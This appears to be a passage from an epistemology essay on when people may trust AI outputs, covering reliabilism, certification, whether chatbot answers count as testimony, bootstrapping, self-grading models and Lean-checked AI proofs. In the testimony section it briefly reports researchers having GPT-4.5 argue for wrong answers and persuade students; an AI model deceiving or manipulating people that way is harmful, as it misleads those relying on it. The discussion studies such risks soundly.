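Humphreys's objection combines two points that need different answers. One concerns the severity of errors, which affects what a user should do without necessarily affecting how confident she should be. If two systems each make 10 errors in 10,000 lists, but only one system's errors include fatal doses, she should have the same credence of 0.999 in a list from either. She still has much more reason to check the lists from the system that makes fatal errors.

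Serious errors can also undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about", as Humphreys says. If a system lists a patient's postcode as a dose, that single error suggests that its many successes did not come from the ability people credited it with. Its record on ordinary letters may be as good as before, but a user should be less confident that it will do as well on unusual ones.

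Testing alone is a slow way to rule out rare errors. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 300,000 checked letters without a fatal mistake to be 95% confident that such mistakes occur less than once in 100,000. By contrast, an engineer could have found the fault in Ariane 5 without a launch, by comparing the largest possible value with the space available to store it.

### The user as part of the process

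Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it assigns reliability to the wrong thing. The theory is about whether a person's belief is justified, and that belief depends on both what the computer displays and how the person interprets it. Their example comes from KIARA, a project to develop robots that explore dangerous places for the emergency services. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice could conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious.

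Suppose 90 of every 100 such labels are correct. The novice believes all of them, so 90% of her beliefs are true. The expert knows that the system often mistakes cupboards for doors, looks at the camera image and withholds judgment on 12 labels, 8 of which are false. She believes the other 88, of which 86, or about 98%, are true. The computer performs identically for both, but the expert's way of forming beliefs is more reliable. Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that the novice's mistake is realistic.

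Treating the process as wider than the algorithm corrects the computational version of reliabilism more than it departs from reliabilism itself, since Goldman had already located the process inside the believer. It also means that the hospital should test the lists that staff accept as well as those the model produces. Durán's 2025 paper takes the same view of the process, though Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out what follows.

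Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for reliability should rise with the stakes. They use a familiar case about someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. People may say she knows the bank will be open if little depends on the deposit, but if a delay would be disastrous, they may say she doesn't know until she has checked the hours. By the same reasoning, beliefs based on a robot's radiation map must be true very often to count as reliably formed. The type of error matters too, since a missed source of radiation can be worse than a false alarm.

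Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that some philosophers deny that practical stakes affect knowledge or justification. Those philosophers can still accept most of the practical advice. If an error would be 100 times as bad as having to run a check that is certain to find it, a user should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. That threshold depends on the stakes even if her credence does not.

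### Relying on certification

Most people who use a system or are affected by it cannot gather the four kinds of evidence themselves, and even scientists often can't. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, notes that clinicians adopt image-analysis models without full access to the training data or systematic knowledge of how the models fail elsewhere. Trust then often depends on an institution's reputation, past use or published performance figures.

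Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards under the scrutiny of other experts. A certifier can examine material a company keeps from the public, and can run more tests than any one user could. It should receive what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. It should also assess how users are trained. KIARA's radiation map, for example, is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an operator who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

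A construction model doesn't explain individual outputs, but it reveals something about how the system works. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that computational reliabilism requires some transparency. They also think that some sensitive uses may morally require an explanation, however reliable the system is.

A certificate gives a user a reason for confidence only if she has grounds to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think she usually does in liberal democracies, where free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. The certificate's scope also matters. A radiation map's purpose is fairly easy to state, but a general assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and its developer may change the model behind it. A useful certificate would have to name the version, the kinds of question and the kinds of user that the certifier tested.

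### Why deep learning fits neither instruments nor experts

Duede accepts that scientists can properly rely on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, including language models. He argues that none of the familiar accounts explains what makes that reliance proper.

The simplest reason to trust an opaque system without explaining it is its track record. Duede gives two reasons why good results on test data are not enough. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Real data may also contain so many kinds of unusual cases that even a large test covers only a small fraction of them.

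These are strong reasons to doubt that a record will carry over to new conditions. They are weaker if a user tests a random sample of the questions she will keep asking, because her estimate of the error rate is then sound even if she has not seen every kind of unusual question. She may still learn little about the worst errors.

People usually trust an instrument for more than its track record. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron knocks others loose until there is a measurable charge. Physical law connects the reading to the radiation. Users don't need to understand the law. Astronomers in the seventeenth century, for example, relied on telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of refraction. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by calculation. Scientists trust them because they know which mathematical principles the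 calculation applies and when those principles hold.

Like a simulation, a neural network works by calculation, but scientists don't know what principles it has learned or where those principles stop applying. Duede concludes that trust in the network can't have the same basis as trust in a simulation. It can't have the same basis as trust in a Geiger counter either, because no physical process directly ties the network's output to the fact in question.

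Experts are trustworthy for a different reason. A physicist may accept a theorem without assessing the proof herself, because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede argues that such trust must eventually lead back to a person who can evaluate the reasons. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them.

Duede was writing about networks that classify and predict. A language model can write out a proof for a mathematician to check. If the proof is valid, it supports the theorem whether or not it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Duede's argument still applies when the model only asserts that the theorem is true.

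His contrast with physical instruments may be too sharp. People used mercury thermometers long before they could explain them, because they had seen that mercury expanded consistently with temperature. They also had to discover by testing where the instruments failed. The important difference is how far test results generalize to untested cases. Mercury that has expanded steadily between 10 and 20 degrees will almost certainly do so at 15. Nobody knows enough about what a network has learned to say which untested questions are similar enough to the tested ones for the results to apply.

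### What inspection adds to a good record

Suppose one program calls an animal a wolf whenever there is snow in the photograph, and another judges by the shape of the face. In the test photographs, 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies are in snow, so the first program is right 95% of the time. The second is equally accurate. More photographs of the same kind would not show which program was better, and a user who will only see such photographs has no reason to care. In summer, though, the first program would call every animal a husky. If half of them were wolves, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the second program might do as well as before.

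Inspection is therefore most useful when conditions change. The user discussed earlier, who had a good record of history answers, had a credence of only about 0.73 in a yes-no medical answer because she gave the record a 60% chance of carrying over. If inspection gave her good reason to raise that chance to 90%, her credence should rise to about 0.85. Inspection could also reveal a shortcut that worked only in history, and then her credence should fall. Inspection would usually change her credence much less for another history question, because the record already applies there.

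Current inspection methods rarely give such clear results for neural networks. Duede notes that most of them explain how a network responds to particular inputs without revealing general rules that would show where it will fail. Some are also fragile. Žliobaitė similarly notes that in scientific measurement, explaining one output may do little to show whether the system is measuring the right thing.

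Testing a system in the new conditions is therefore often better than explaining it. Someone who worries about snow can collect summer photographs, and the hospital can check letters from the new clinic before it relies on the model there. Where such tests are possible, a user can properly have high credence in an opaque system's output without an explanation. Inspection is harder to replace when nobody knows which conditions to test, when the right answers won't be available for years, or when the feared error is so rare and harmful that waiting for it would be reckless.

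## Whether an AI answer is an instrument reading or testimony

A user who can neither test nor inspect an assistant might ask whether she can take its word, as people take one another's. Philosophers call what one person tells another testimony. An assistant's answer looks like testimony because it is a sentence in reply to a question, but it comes from a machine, as a thermometer reading does. The classification matters because many philosophers set different conditions for believing testimony and believing an instrument reading.

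The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether testimony is a basic source of justification or whether its force reduces to that of perception, memory and inference. Reductionists think it reduces, so a hearer needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as a history of true statements. Anti-reductionists think it is basic, so a hearer with no reason for doubt may believe a speaker. Users of an instrument aren't usually entitled to trust it by default. They need evidence that it is reliable, or at least a background of competent design and upkeep.

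Suppose a hiker in a mountain hut at 2,000 metres wants to know the temperature at which water boils there. She could get the true sentence "Water boils here at about 93 degrees" from a friend, a reference book for mountaineers, a chatbot, or a thermometer in the pot that displays its reading in words. An anti-reductionist would say she may believe the friend and the book's author straight away, while a reductionist would first want to know how often they are right about such things. Both would normally want evidence that the thermometer is reliable. Their view of the chatbot depends on whether they group it with the friend or with the thermometer.

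### Conditions for trusting an instrument

According to Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Keith Lehrer's 1995 standard requires a user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer possible objections to what it shows. Ernest Sosa asks for less. According to Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Sosa requires that the instrument actually be reliable and that the user have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it give good results repeatedly or having heard from others that it works. People need no such basis for trusting their senses, which Sosa regards as a gift of evolution.

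Sosa also treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge, with language as the instrument. On this view, the hiker's four sources would all have to meet the same standard, and it would matter much less whether the chatbot's answer is an instrument reading or testimony. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) objects that people say so many false things that testimony would give no knowledge if it had to be generally reliable to do so. But Sosa could ask how reliable a particular speaker is on a particular subject, as one must with an assistant.

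They also object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, and standard time is a weighted average of several. Iizuka replies that someone who reads 1:55:06 on a clock believes only that it is about that time. The user needs stability, a constant relation between the reading and the facts. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast never shows the right time, but it is useful to an owner who knows it is fast.

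Sanford Goldberg treats speakers and instruments differently. When a hearer believes a speaker, Goldberg counts the speaker's thinking as part of the process that produced the belief, so a careless speaker makes that process less reliable (Gerken examines this claim at length in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*). In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) denies that the same holds for a mere mechanism such as a clock.

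An instrument's user still depends on other people. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that social practices entitle the user to expect that designers and manufacturers have made the instrument reliable and easy to interpret. A user who knows how these practices work can infer that people probably follow the norms of these practices, even for an instrument she has never tested. On this view, if people are entitled to expect that someone maintains Russell's stopped clock, and nobody does, the man who reads it may lack justification as well as knowledge.

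The hiker can rely on the thermometer in this way because manufacturers have long known how to make good ones and buyers return bad ones. The practices behind chatbots are newer, and not all of them are meant to produce the reliability she needs. The usual tests reward guessing, so a developer who follows normal practice may produce a system that guesses. She also learns less about the chatbot from using it, because it answers questions on almost any subject, while a thermometer measures one quantity.

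### Whether a machine can testify

Freiman finds three assumptions behind the usual view that only people can testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a proper object of trust. On this view, the hiker's friend and the book's author can testify, but the chatbot cannot. Freiman also rejects the suggestion that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone whose writing its developers used to train it, because those people did not intend to tell the hiker anything.

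Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". But she thinks a traveller who learns that a machine is announcing departures has as much reason as before to believe the times, because the machine relays what is known. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that copies a sentence from a reliable table of boiling points. It gives much less support for believing a new sentence that the chatbot composes, because nobody may ever have known that sentence to be true.

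*Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (Wheeler 2020) argues that some machines testify. Wheeler claims that, on a reliabilist account of knowledge, testifiers differ from instruments only in that they can deceive, and that people can design robots to deceive. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong 2026) defends AI testimony with a similar argument. Iizuka doubted that widely available assistants could deceive, but Jones and colleagues later had GPT-4.5 argue for wrong answers, and it persuaded many students. GPT-4.5 was following the researchers' instructions, so one could still say that the researchers were the deceivers.

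Even if Wheeler is right, the hiker gains little from counting the chatbot as a testifier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists a speaker's ability to deceive among the arguments for demanding more of hearers, and *Conspiracies and Lyes* builds a sceptical argument against testimony on the fact that lying can be rational for a speaker. A thermometer may be broken, but it has no motive to mislead her. The property that would make the chatbot a testifier is therefore also a reason not to trust it by default. Wheeler's account doesn't offer default trust anyway, since on a reliabilist theory a machine's testimony justifies a belief only if the machine is reliable.

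### Filtering

Iizuka reports that the philosopher Adam Carter has defended anti-reductionism about ChatGPT on the ground that users can filter its answers. Iizuka models this with two numbers. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, and let b be the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, so that she believes a true answer with probability b and a false one with probability 1 − b. The probability that an answer she believes is true is then

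ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, the result is about 0.93, so a good filter can produce well-supported beliefs from a mediocre source.

Iizuka leaves open whether real users filter this well, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they don't. A filter of this kind has an area under the curve equal to b, and Steyvers and colleagues found areas of about 0.6 for people who read a model's ordinary explanations. With b at 0.6, 69% of the resulting beliefs are true if the assistant is right 60% of the time, and 86% are true if it is right 80% of the time. Filtering therefore helps, but not enough to support the running example's credence of 0.97. Newer models' errors won't necessarily be easier to spot.

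People learned to filter out false testimony by dealing with other people, whose errors show differently from a machine's. Freiman and Miller point out that a small error in a computer's input can lead to a large error in its output that a person would notice at once. The friend in the hut would be unlikely to calmly say that the boiling point is 930 degrees. If the hiker treats the chatbot as a person, she may look for signs of hesitation that it doesn't give.

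### Technology-based belief

Freiman thinks beliefs acquired from chatbots are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Accounts of instrument-based belief allow for a non-human source, but they deal with signs, such as a green light or a needle on a dial, and include little about the content of sentences. Accounts of testimony-based belief deal with sentences but assume a human speaker. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases where a non-human source delivers a proposition in natural language.

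This puts the chatbot in a separate category from the friend and the book. The thermometer with the verbal display also belongs there, but it would be an ordinary instrument if it showed only "93 °C". The sensor and the hiker's reasons to trust it are the same either way. The category therefore depends on the form of the output rather than on what makes it likely to be true. As Iizuka observes, Freiman also doesn't say when a technology-based belief is justified, so the hiker can classify her belief but still doesn't know whether she should hold it.

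In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) later proposed the related concept of AI-testimony. Its content must be a proposition, a system must generate and deliver it without direct human involvement, and it must seem to the recipient like something a person would produce. The third condition might exclude the thermometer, whose stock phrases sound like a machine's, but sounding human is not evidence that an output is true.

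Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the user does with an output. The user may take it at face value, and so regard the source as a testifier, or treat it as a sign from which to draw her own conclusion. In one of Iizuka's examples, a person who sees all colours reversed reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who knows about the reversal can conclude that the sky is blue. ChatGPT sometimes translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle. A translator who has noticed this error can likewise substitute the right word.

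On this proposal, the hiker can treat the chatbot as an instrument or as a source of testimony. If she knows that it habitually gives boiling points for sea level, she can infer from an answer of 100 degrees only that it has not adjusted for altitude. This method works only when the errors follow a pattern. People seldom study a friend's mistakes this closely, and might think it rude, but millions of users can test the same chatbot and share what they find.

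### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can assert anything. They rely on Robert Brandom's theory that a person who makes an assertion commits herself to defending it with reasons and acting as if it were true. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says the house is on fire. The child doesn't understand what follows from this, such as the need to grab a favourite toy and run, so can't really mean it.

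Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady think this is because machines lack the kind of face and body through which we recognise remorse, but their argument does not depend on that explanation. If asserting something means having to answer for it, and machines cannot answer for their acts, then machines cannot assert or testify. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it. They think this testimony gap usually goes unnoticed because somebody has already vouched for the machines people rely on, as the thermometer's manufacturer has for the hiker.

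Another of Brandom's examples shows that "worthless" is too strong. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. Brandom denies that the parrot makes a judgment, but he allows a listener to infer that something red is present, because the squawks reliably go with red things. If the parrot squawks at 95% of red objects and 5% of others, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a listener whose credence was 0.5 should raise it to 0.95. She may then use "something red is there" as a premise of her own and defend it by citing the parrot's record.

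The argument does show that "the chatbot said so" is not a complete defence of a claim, because a person who repeats the chatbot's answer must be able to say why the chatbot deserves belief. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a competent observer who has found a machine reliable over time may vouch for it without fully explaining how it works. By that standard, a user with a good record of the chatbot's answers can vouch for it herself, and she has the evidence a reliabilist would want.

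### What a speaker's responsibility adds

A speaker's responsibility can improve a hearer's warrant by making the speaker more reliable. People who expect blame for errors have a reason to check their facts and keep quiet when they are unsure. If the friend speaks only when he feels certain, and his certainty is a good guide to the truth, his silence separates his knowledge from his guesses, as the labels did for the labelling assistant. Kalai and colleagues hope to get a similar effect by penalizing wrong answers, without anyone having to hold the model responsible.

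The friend can also say how he knows. If he says that he measured the temperature that morning, the hiker has a new reason to believe him. A chatbot can give a reason too, but it can't have been there to measure the temperature.

Suppose the friend copies his answer from the chatbot, which is right 80% of the time on such questions, and repeats it without checking it or saying where he got it. Because he has asserted the answer, the hiker can hold him responsible if it is false, and perhaps has the right to pass any challenge on to him. But his responsibility does not make the answer more likely to be true. If she knows what he did and nothing else relevant, her credence should be 0.8, the same as if she had read the answer on his screen.

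Stephen Wright, whom Freiman and Miller quote, would resist a purely reliabilist account because a hearer can have attitudes towards a speaker that make no sense towards an instrument. That may explain why being misled by a friend hurts more than misreading a clock, but not why the copied sentence should be more credible. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take the reliabilist side in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They hold that an AI system needs no intentions to yield justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth.

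### Whether a company can answer for its product

Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program. A chatbot can't take responsibility for its answers, and the company behind it can do so only in part. The company can vouch for how often its product is right on questions of a certain kind, but it can't vouch for each answer as an author can. An author wrote the reference book's sentence about boiling water, and an editor may have checked it, whereas nobody at the company read the chatbot's sentence before the hiker did. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they were in no position to vouch for.

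Legal or commercial liability could still make the product more accurate, at least where customers notice mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes 200 errors per 1,000 answers, customers would notice 50 of them, and the company eliminates exactly those. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the answers are no better on questions where errors go unnoticed. If the company also promised to pay for any loss, the hiker could reasonably act on an answer at a lower credence. Her credence shouldn't change unless the promise was evidence that the company had tested its product and expected few claims.

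### Users with and without a known error rate

The classification makes almost no difference to a user who knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time on questions like hers. A reductionist and a defender of the instrument view will both accept this record as the evidence they require. An anti-reductionist will treat the 20% error rate as a reason for doubt, as she would if a friend had the same record. Without other evidence, all three should recommend a credence of about 0.8 in the assistant's answer.

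If a user has no record of the AI's accuracy, the advice initially depends on whether they accept the anti-reductionist's default trust. That default works like the more trusting starting assumption described earlier, an expected accuracy of two-thirds instead of one-half. On a yes-no question with even odds, a user with this default should move to 0.67 on hearing an answer, while a user without it should stay at 0.5. If each then checks five answers and finds four right, their expected accuracies become 0.75 and 0.71, and further checks bring them closer.

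Most adults, however, have heard mixed reports about chatbots, which weaken any default warrant for believing them but also supply some of the evidence a reductionist wants. The positions differ most clearly for a child who has heard no such reports and asks a voice assistant about boiling water. An anti-reductionist who counts the answer as testimony can say that the child may believe it, as she may believe a parent. Someone who counts it as an instrument reading has to find the child's warrant elsewhere, perhaps in the care of the people who built the device or gave it to her.

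## Checking outputs with the instrument itself and with independent means

A user with no record of an assistant's accuracy can start one by checking its answers, but some procedures that look like checks could never reveal an error. Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells it as the case of Roxanne, who forms her beliefs about her car's fuel level by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but Roxanne has never looked into this and has no justification for believing or doubting that it is.

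### The driver and the fuel gauge

On the first day Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she infers in the same way that it was right again. After ten days she credits the gauge with ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that it is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, because she checked each reading against itself. The probability of ten matches out of ten is 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence in its reliability should not change.

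Suppose she first thought the gauge was right 80% of the time. She should have expected about eight correct readings in ten days, and at the end she should still think about eight were correct. She can count ten only by treating each credence of 0.8 as certainty. A user who counts an assistant's answers as right because they convinced her makes the same mistake.

Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism. If a reliable process is enough for justification, Roxanne's beliefs about the fuel are justified, and so are her beliefs about what the gauge reads, since she can see it. Reliabilists then have trouble explaining why she may not combine the two. Some philosophers accept that she may, but Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds their attempts to defend this inadequate.

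Stewart Cohen calls the result easy knowledge, and his version also applies to sight. Dina, the gallery visitor, sees a sculpture that looks red, concludes that it is red, and deduces that it is not a white sculpture under hidden red lights. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.49 that the sculpture was red, 0.5 that it was white in ordinary light, and 0.01 that it was white under red lights. The red appearance rules out a white sculpture in ordinary light, so her credence that it is white under red lights should double to 0.02, though she can still be 98% confident that it is not.

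Philosophers disagree about where such reasoning goes wrong. Barnett holds that we may not appeal to a questionable source on any matter, so Roxanne's mistake is to believe the first reading. This seems too strong for credences, because even a source with a 50% chance of being random can be evidence. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) opposes banning all reasoning of Roxanne's type and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism. Titelbaum objects to "no-lose" investigations, which can support a claim but never undermine it. Similarly, in probability, if one outcome of a check would raise a user's credence, some other possible outcome must lower it.

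### The experimenters' regress

Scientists face a related problem when nobody yet knows what a new instrument should find. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who, from the late 1960s, were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between stars. Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other groups did not. To judge whether a detector was good, the physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins named this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone could not end the dispute, and that the physicists also had to negotiate which experiments to count as competent.

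One remedy is to give the instrument a signal of known value. Physicists could apply an artificial pulse of known size to a detector, just as a developer can ask an assistant exam questions with known answers. Collins pointed out that this works only if the artificial signal resembles the real one in the ways that matter. Anyone who relies on an assistant's exam results when asking it something new likewise assumes that the new question is relevantly similar to the exam questions.

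### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of its true answers. The value of a pass depends on how many false answers the checker passes. If it passes 20% of them, then out of 1,000 answers it passes 760 true ones and 40 false ones, and a pass should raise the user's credence from 0.8 to 0.95. If it passes 95% of the false answers, it passes 760 true ones and 190 false ones, and her credence should stay at 0.8.

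| Share of false answers the checker passes | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The checker passes 95% of true answers in every row. A developer who tested it only on true answers would get the same score each time and learn nothing about how much a pass should raise her confidence in an answer. She also has to test it on answers she knows are false.

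### Models that grade their own answers

A model that grades its own answers can be in much the same position as Roxanne. If it named the wrong author because its training text often credits a line to the wrong person, the same text will probably lead it to approve the answer. But if it made a slip in a long calculation, rechecking may find it. This fits Tan and colleagues' results, in which models were worse at recognising errors they repeated than errors that changed between attempts. Using a different model to grade helps less than one might hope, because models that both miss a question often choose the same wrong answer.

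Many rounds of review by strong models can still miss an error. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that 12 rounds with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a piece of number theory. OSVerify, a program from Liu's own group, found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one AI agent proposes possible errors and another checks whether each is real. The way the search was organised therefore seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model. But this is a single case that Liu selected to illustrate the program, and it doesn't provide a pass rate for either method.

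Suppose a checker passes every true proof and 19% of false ones. If each round were independent, 12 passes would be overwhelming evidence, because a false proof would have only about two chances in a billion of passing them all. But the same 19% could arise if the checker always passes one false proof out of ten, because it can't detect the error, and passes each of the others 10% of the time. In that case, one pass raises a credence of 0.8 to about 0.95, and 12 passes raise it only to about 0.98, because nearly all the false proofs that pass every round contain errors the checker can't detect.

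A checker's alarms and its passes also need separate tests. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed every error that an AI judge had flagged in a set of AI-written proofs and confirmed 26 of the 29. The three false alarms arose because the judge compared the AI proofs with human ones that also covered cube numbers, although the propositions were only about squares. About 90% of the judge's alarms were therefore correct. That figure does not show how reliable a pass is, because it would be the same whether the proofs contained 27 errors or 200.

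### Checks that fail in different ways

An independent check can come from an instrument that the user doesn't already know to be reliable. Suppose Roxanne fills her tank and uses the pump's meter to work out how full it was before. She thinks the fuel gauge and the meter each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one would give one of ten levels at random. If they agree, her credence that the gauge is reliable should rise from 0.5 to about 0.85. If they agree again the next time she fills up, it should rise to about 0.98. Her credence that the meter is reliable should rise by the same amount. Agreement is much more likely if both instruments work, so it supports both of them. This avoids the regress because she doesn't have to establish first that either one works.

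The calculation assumes that the gauge and the meter fail independently. If the car also had a digital display that took its figure from the gauge's sensor, the gauge and the display would agree even when the sensor was stuck, so comparing them would be bootstrapping again.

Astronomers eventually had an independent check on their gravitational-wave detectors. In August 2017 the detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny changes in distance, registered a wave. About two seconds later a satellite registered a burst of gamma rays, which a fault in the detectors would not have produced. Telescopes then found a new point of light in the same part of the sky.

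The simplest independent check on an assistant's output is often to wait and see, for example, whether it rains or whether a program runs. But the user may have to act before she finds out.

She can also open the sources that the assistant cites, but she has to read them to check that they support the claim. Suppose half of an assistant's case citations are false, and three-fifths of the false ones name real cases in which the court decided something else. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists should raise her credence in the citation from 0.5 to about 0.63. She would learn much more by reading the judgment. But a source gives no independent support if its writer copied the claim from an assistant.

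### Computer proofs, from the four-colour theorem to Lean

In mathematics, a reader can check a claim by going through each step of its proof, unless the proof is too long for anyone to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and had a computer work through them. Liu notes that their proof started a long debate over whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof at all.

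Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem were relying on a kind of experiment, the running of a program, and so had to change their idea of what a proof is. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a belief based on a computer proof can still have a priori warrant, meaning warrant whose force does not come from experience. On his view, a reader's eyes only give her access to the output, as they do when she reads a mathematician's proof. On either view, her credence in the theorem should depend on how likely the program was to report success if the theorem was false.

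Proof assistants reduce how much software a reader has to trust. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that the proof assistant Coq had checked down to its basic logical steps. Lean, which much recent AI work uses, works similarly. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A model may find the proof by guesswork or by an enormous search, but the kernel checks only the finished steps, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result.

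A reader can therefore accept the theorem without knowing how reliable the model is. Liu describes an extreme example from November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Nobody could read the whole proof, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

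### What a Lean check leaves open

The reader still has to trust the kernel. Its small size makes a serious bug less likely, and programmers have written other checkers that can repeat its work. She also needs to know that the author has not left gaps or added assumptions. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author omit a proof, and an author could introduce a false statement as an axiom. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard LeanEval guards against this by rechecking each submission in isolation and allowing no additional axioms.

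The formal statement is a greater risk, because Lean cannot check that it expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this may state and correctly prove a different theorem from the one she intended.

Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed them all by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The audit revealed mistakes in 11 of the formal statements and, in 7 other cases, an assumption missing from the published paper. These assumptions were usually trivial, but the theorems were false without them. One paper, for example, gave an upper bound that falls to zero when a certain quantity equals 1, although the number it bounds is always positive. FormalConjectures,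 a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind.

The audit succeeded where a model's check of its own work often fails, probably because people and models tend to overlook different things. It also shows how much the value of a Lean proof depends on whether the theorem is stated correctly. If each of the 11 mistakes would have let a false theorem through, a false claim would pass 22% of the time. Even if every true claim passed, a Lean proof would then raise a credence of 0.8 only to about 0.95. The real risk is lower, since some mistakes make a statement impossible to prove rather than too easy. Browning and colleagues corrected all 11 before releasing the collection, and nobody has found another since.

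The written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it returned a correct one with the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. This established the theorem but did not support the original argument.

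They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than the number it controls in the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five more, so it is weaker. Another estimate in the code differs from the paper's in both form and proof.

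Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the problem unlikely to be fatal and reports OpenAI's suggestion that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the code, but anyone who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in their own research has to check the written argument.

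Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). A mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to many prominent open problems, as Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only the model's written argument and whatever checks people have made since.

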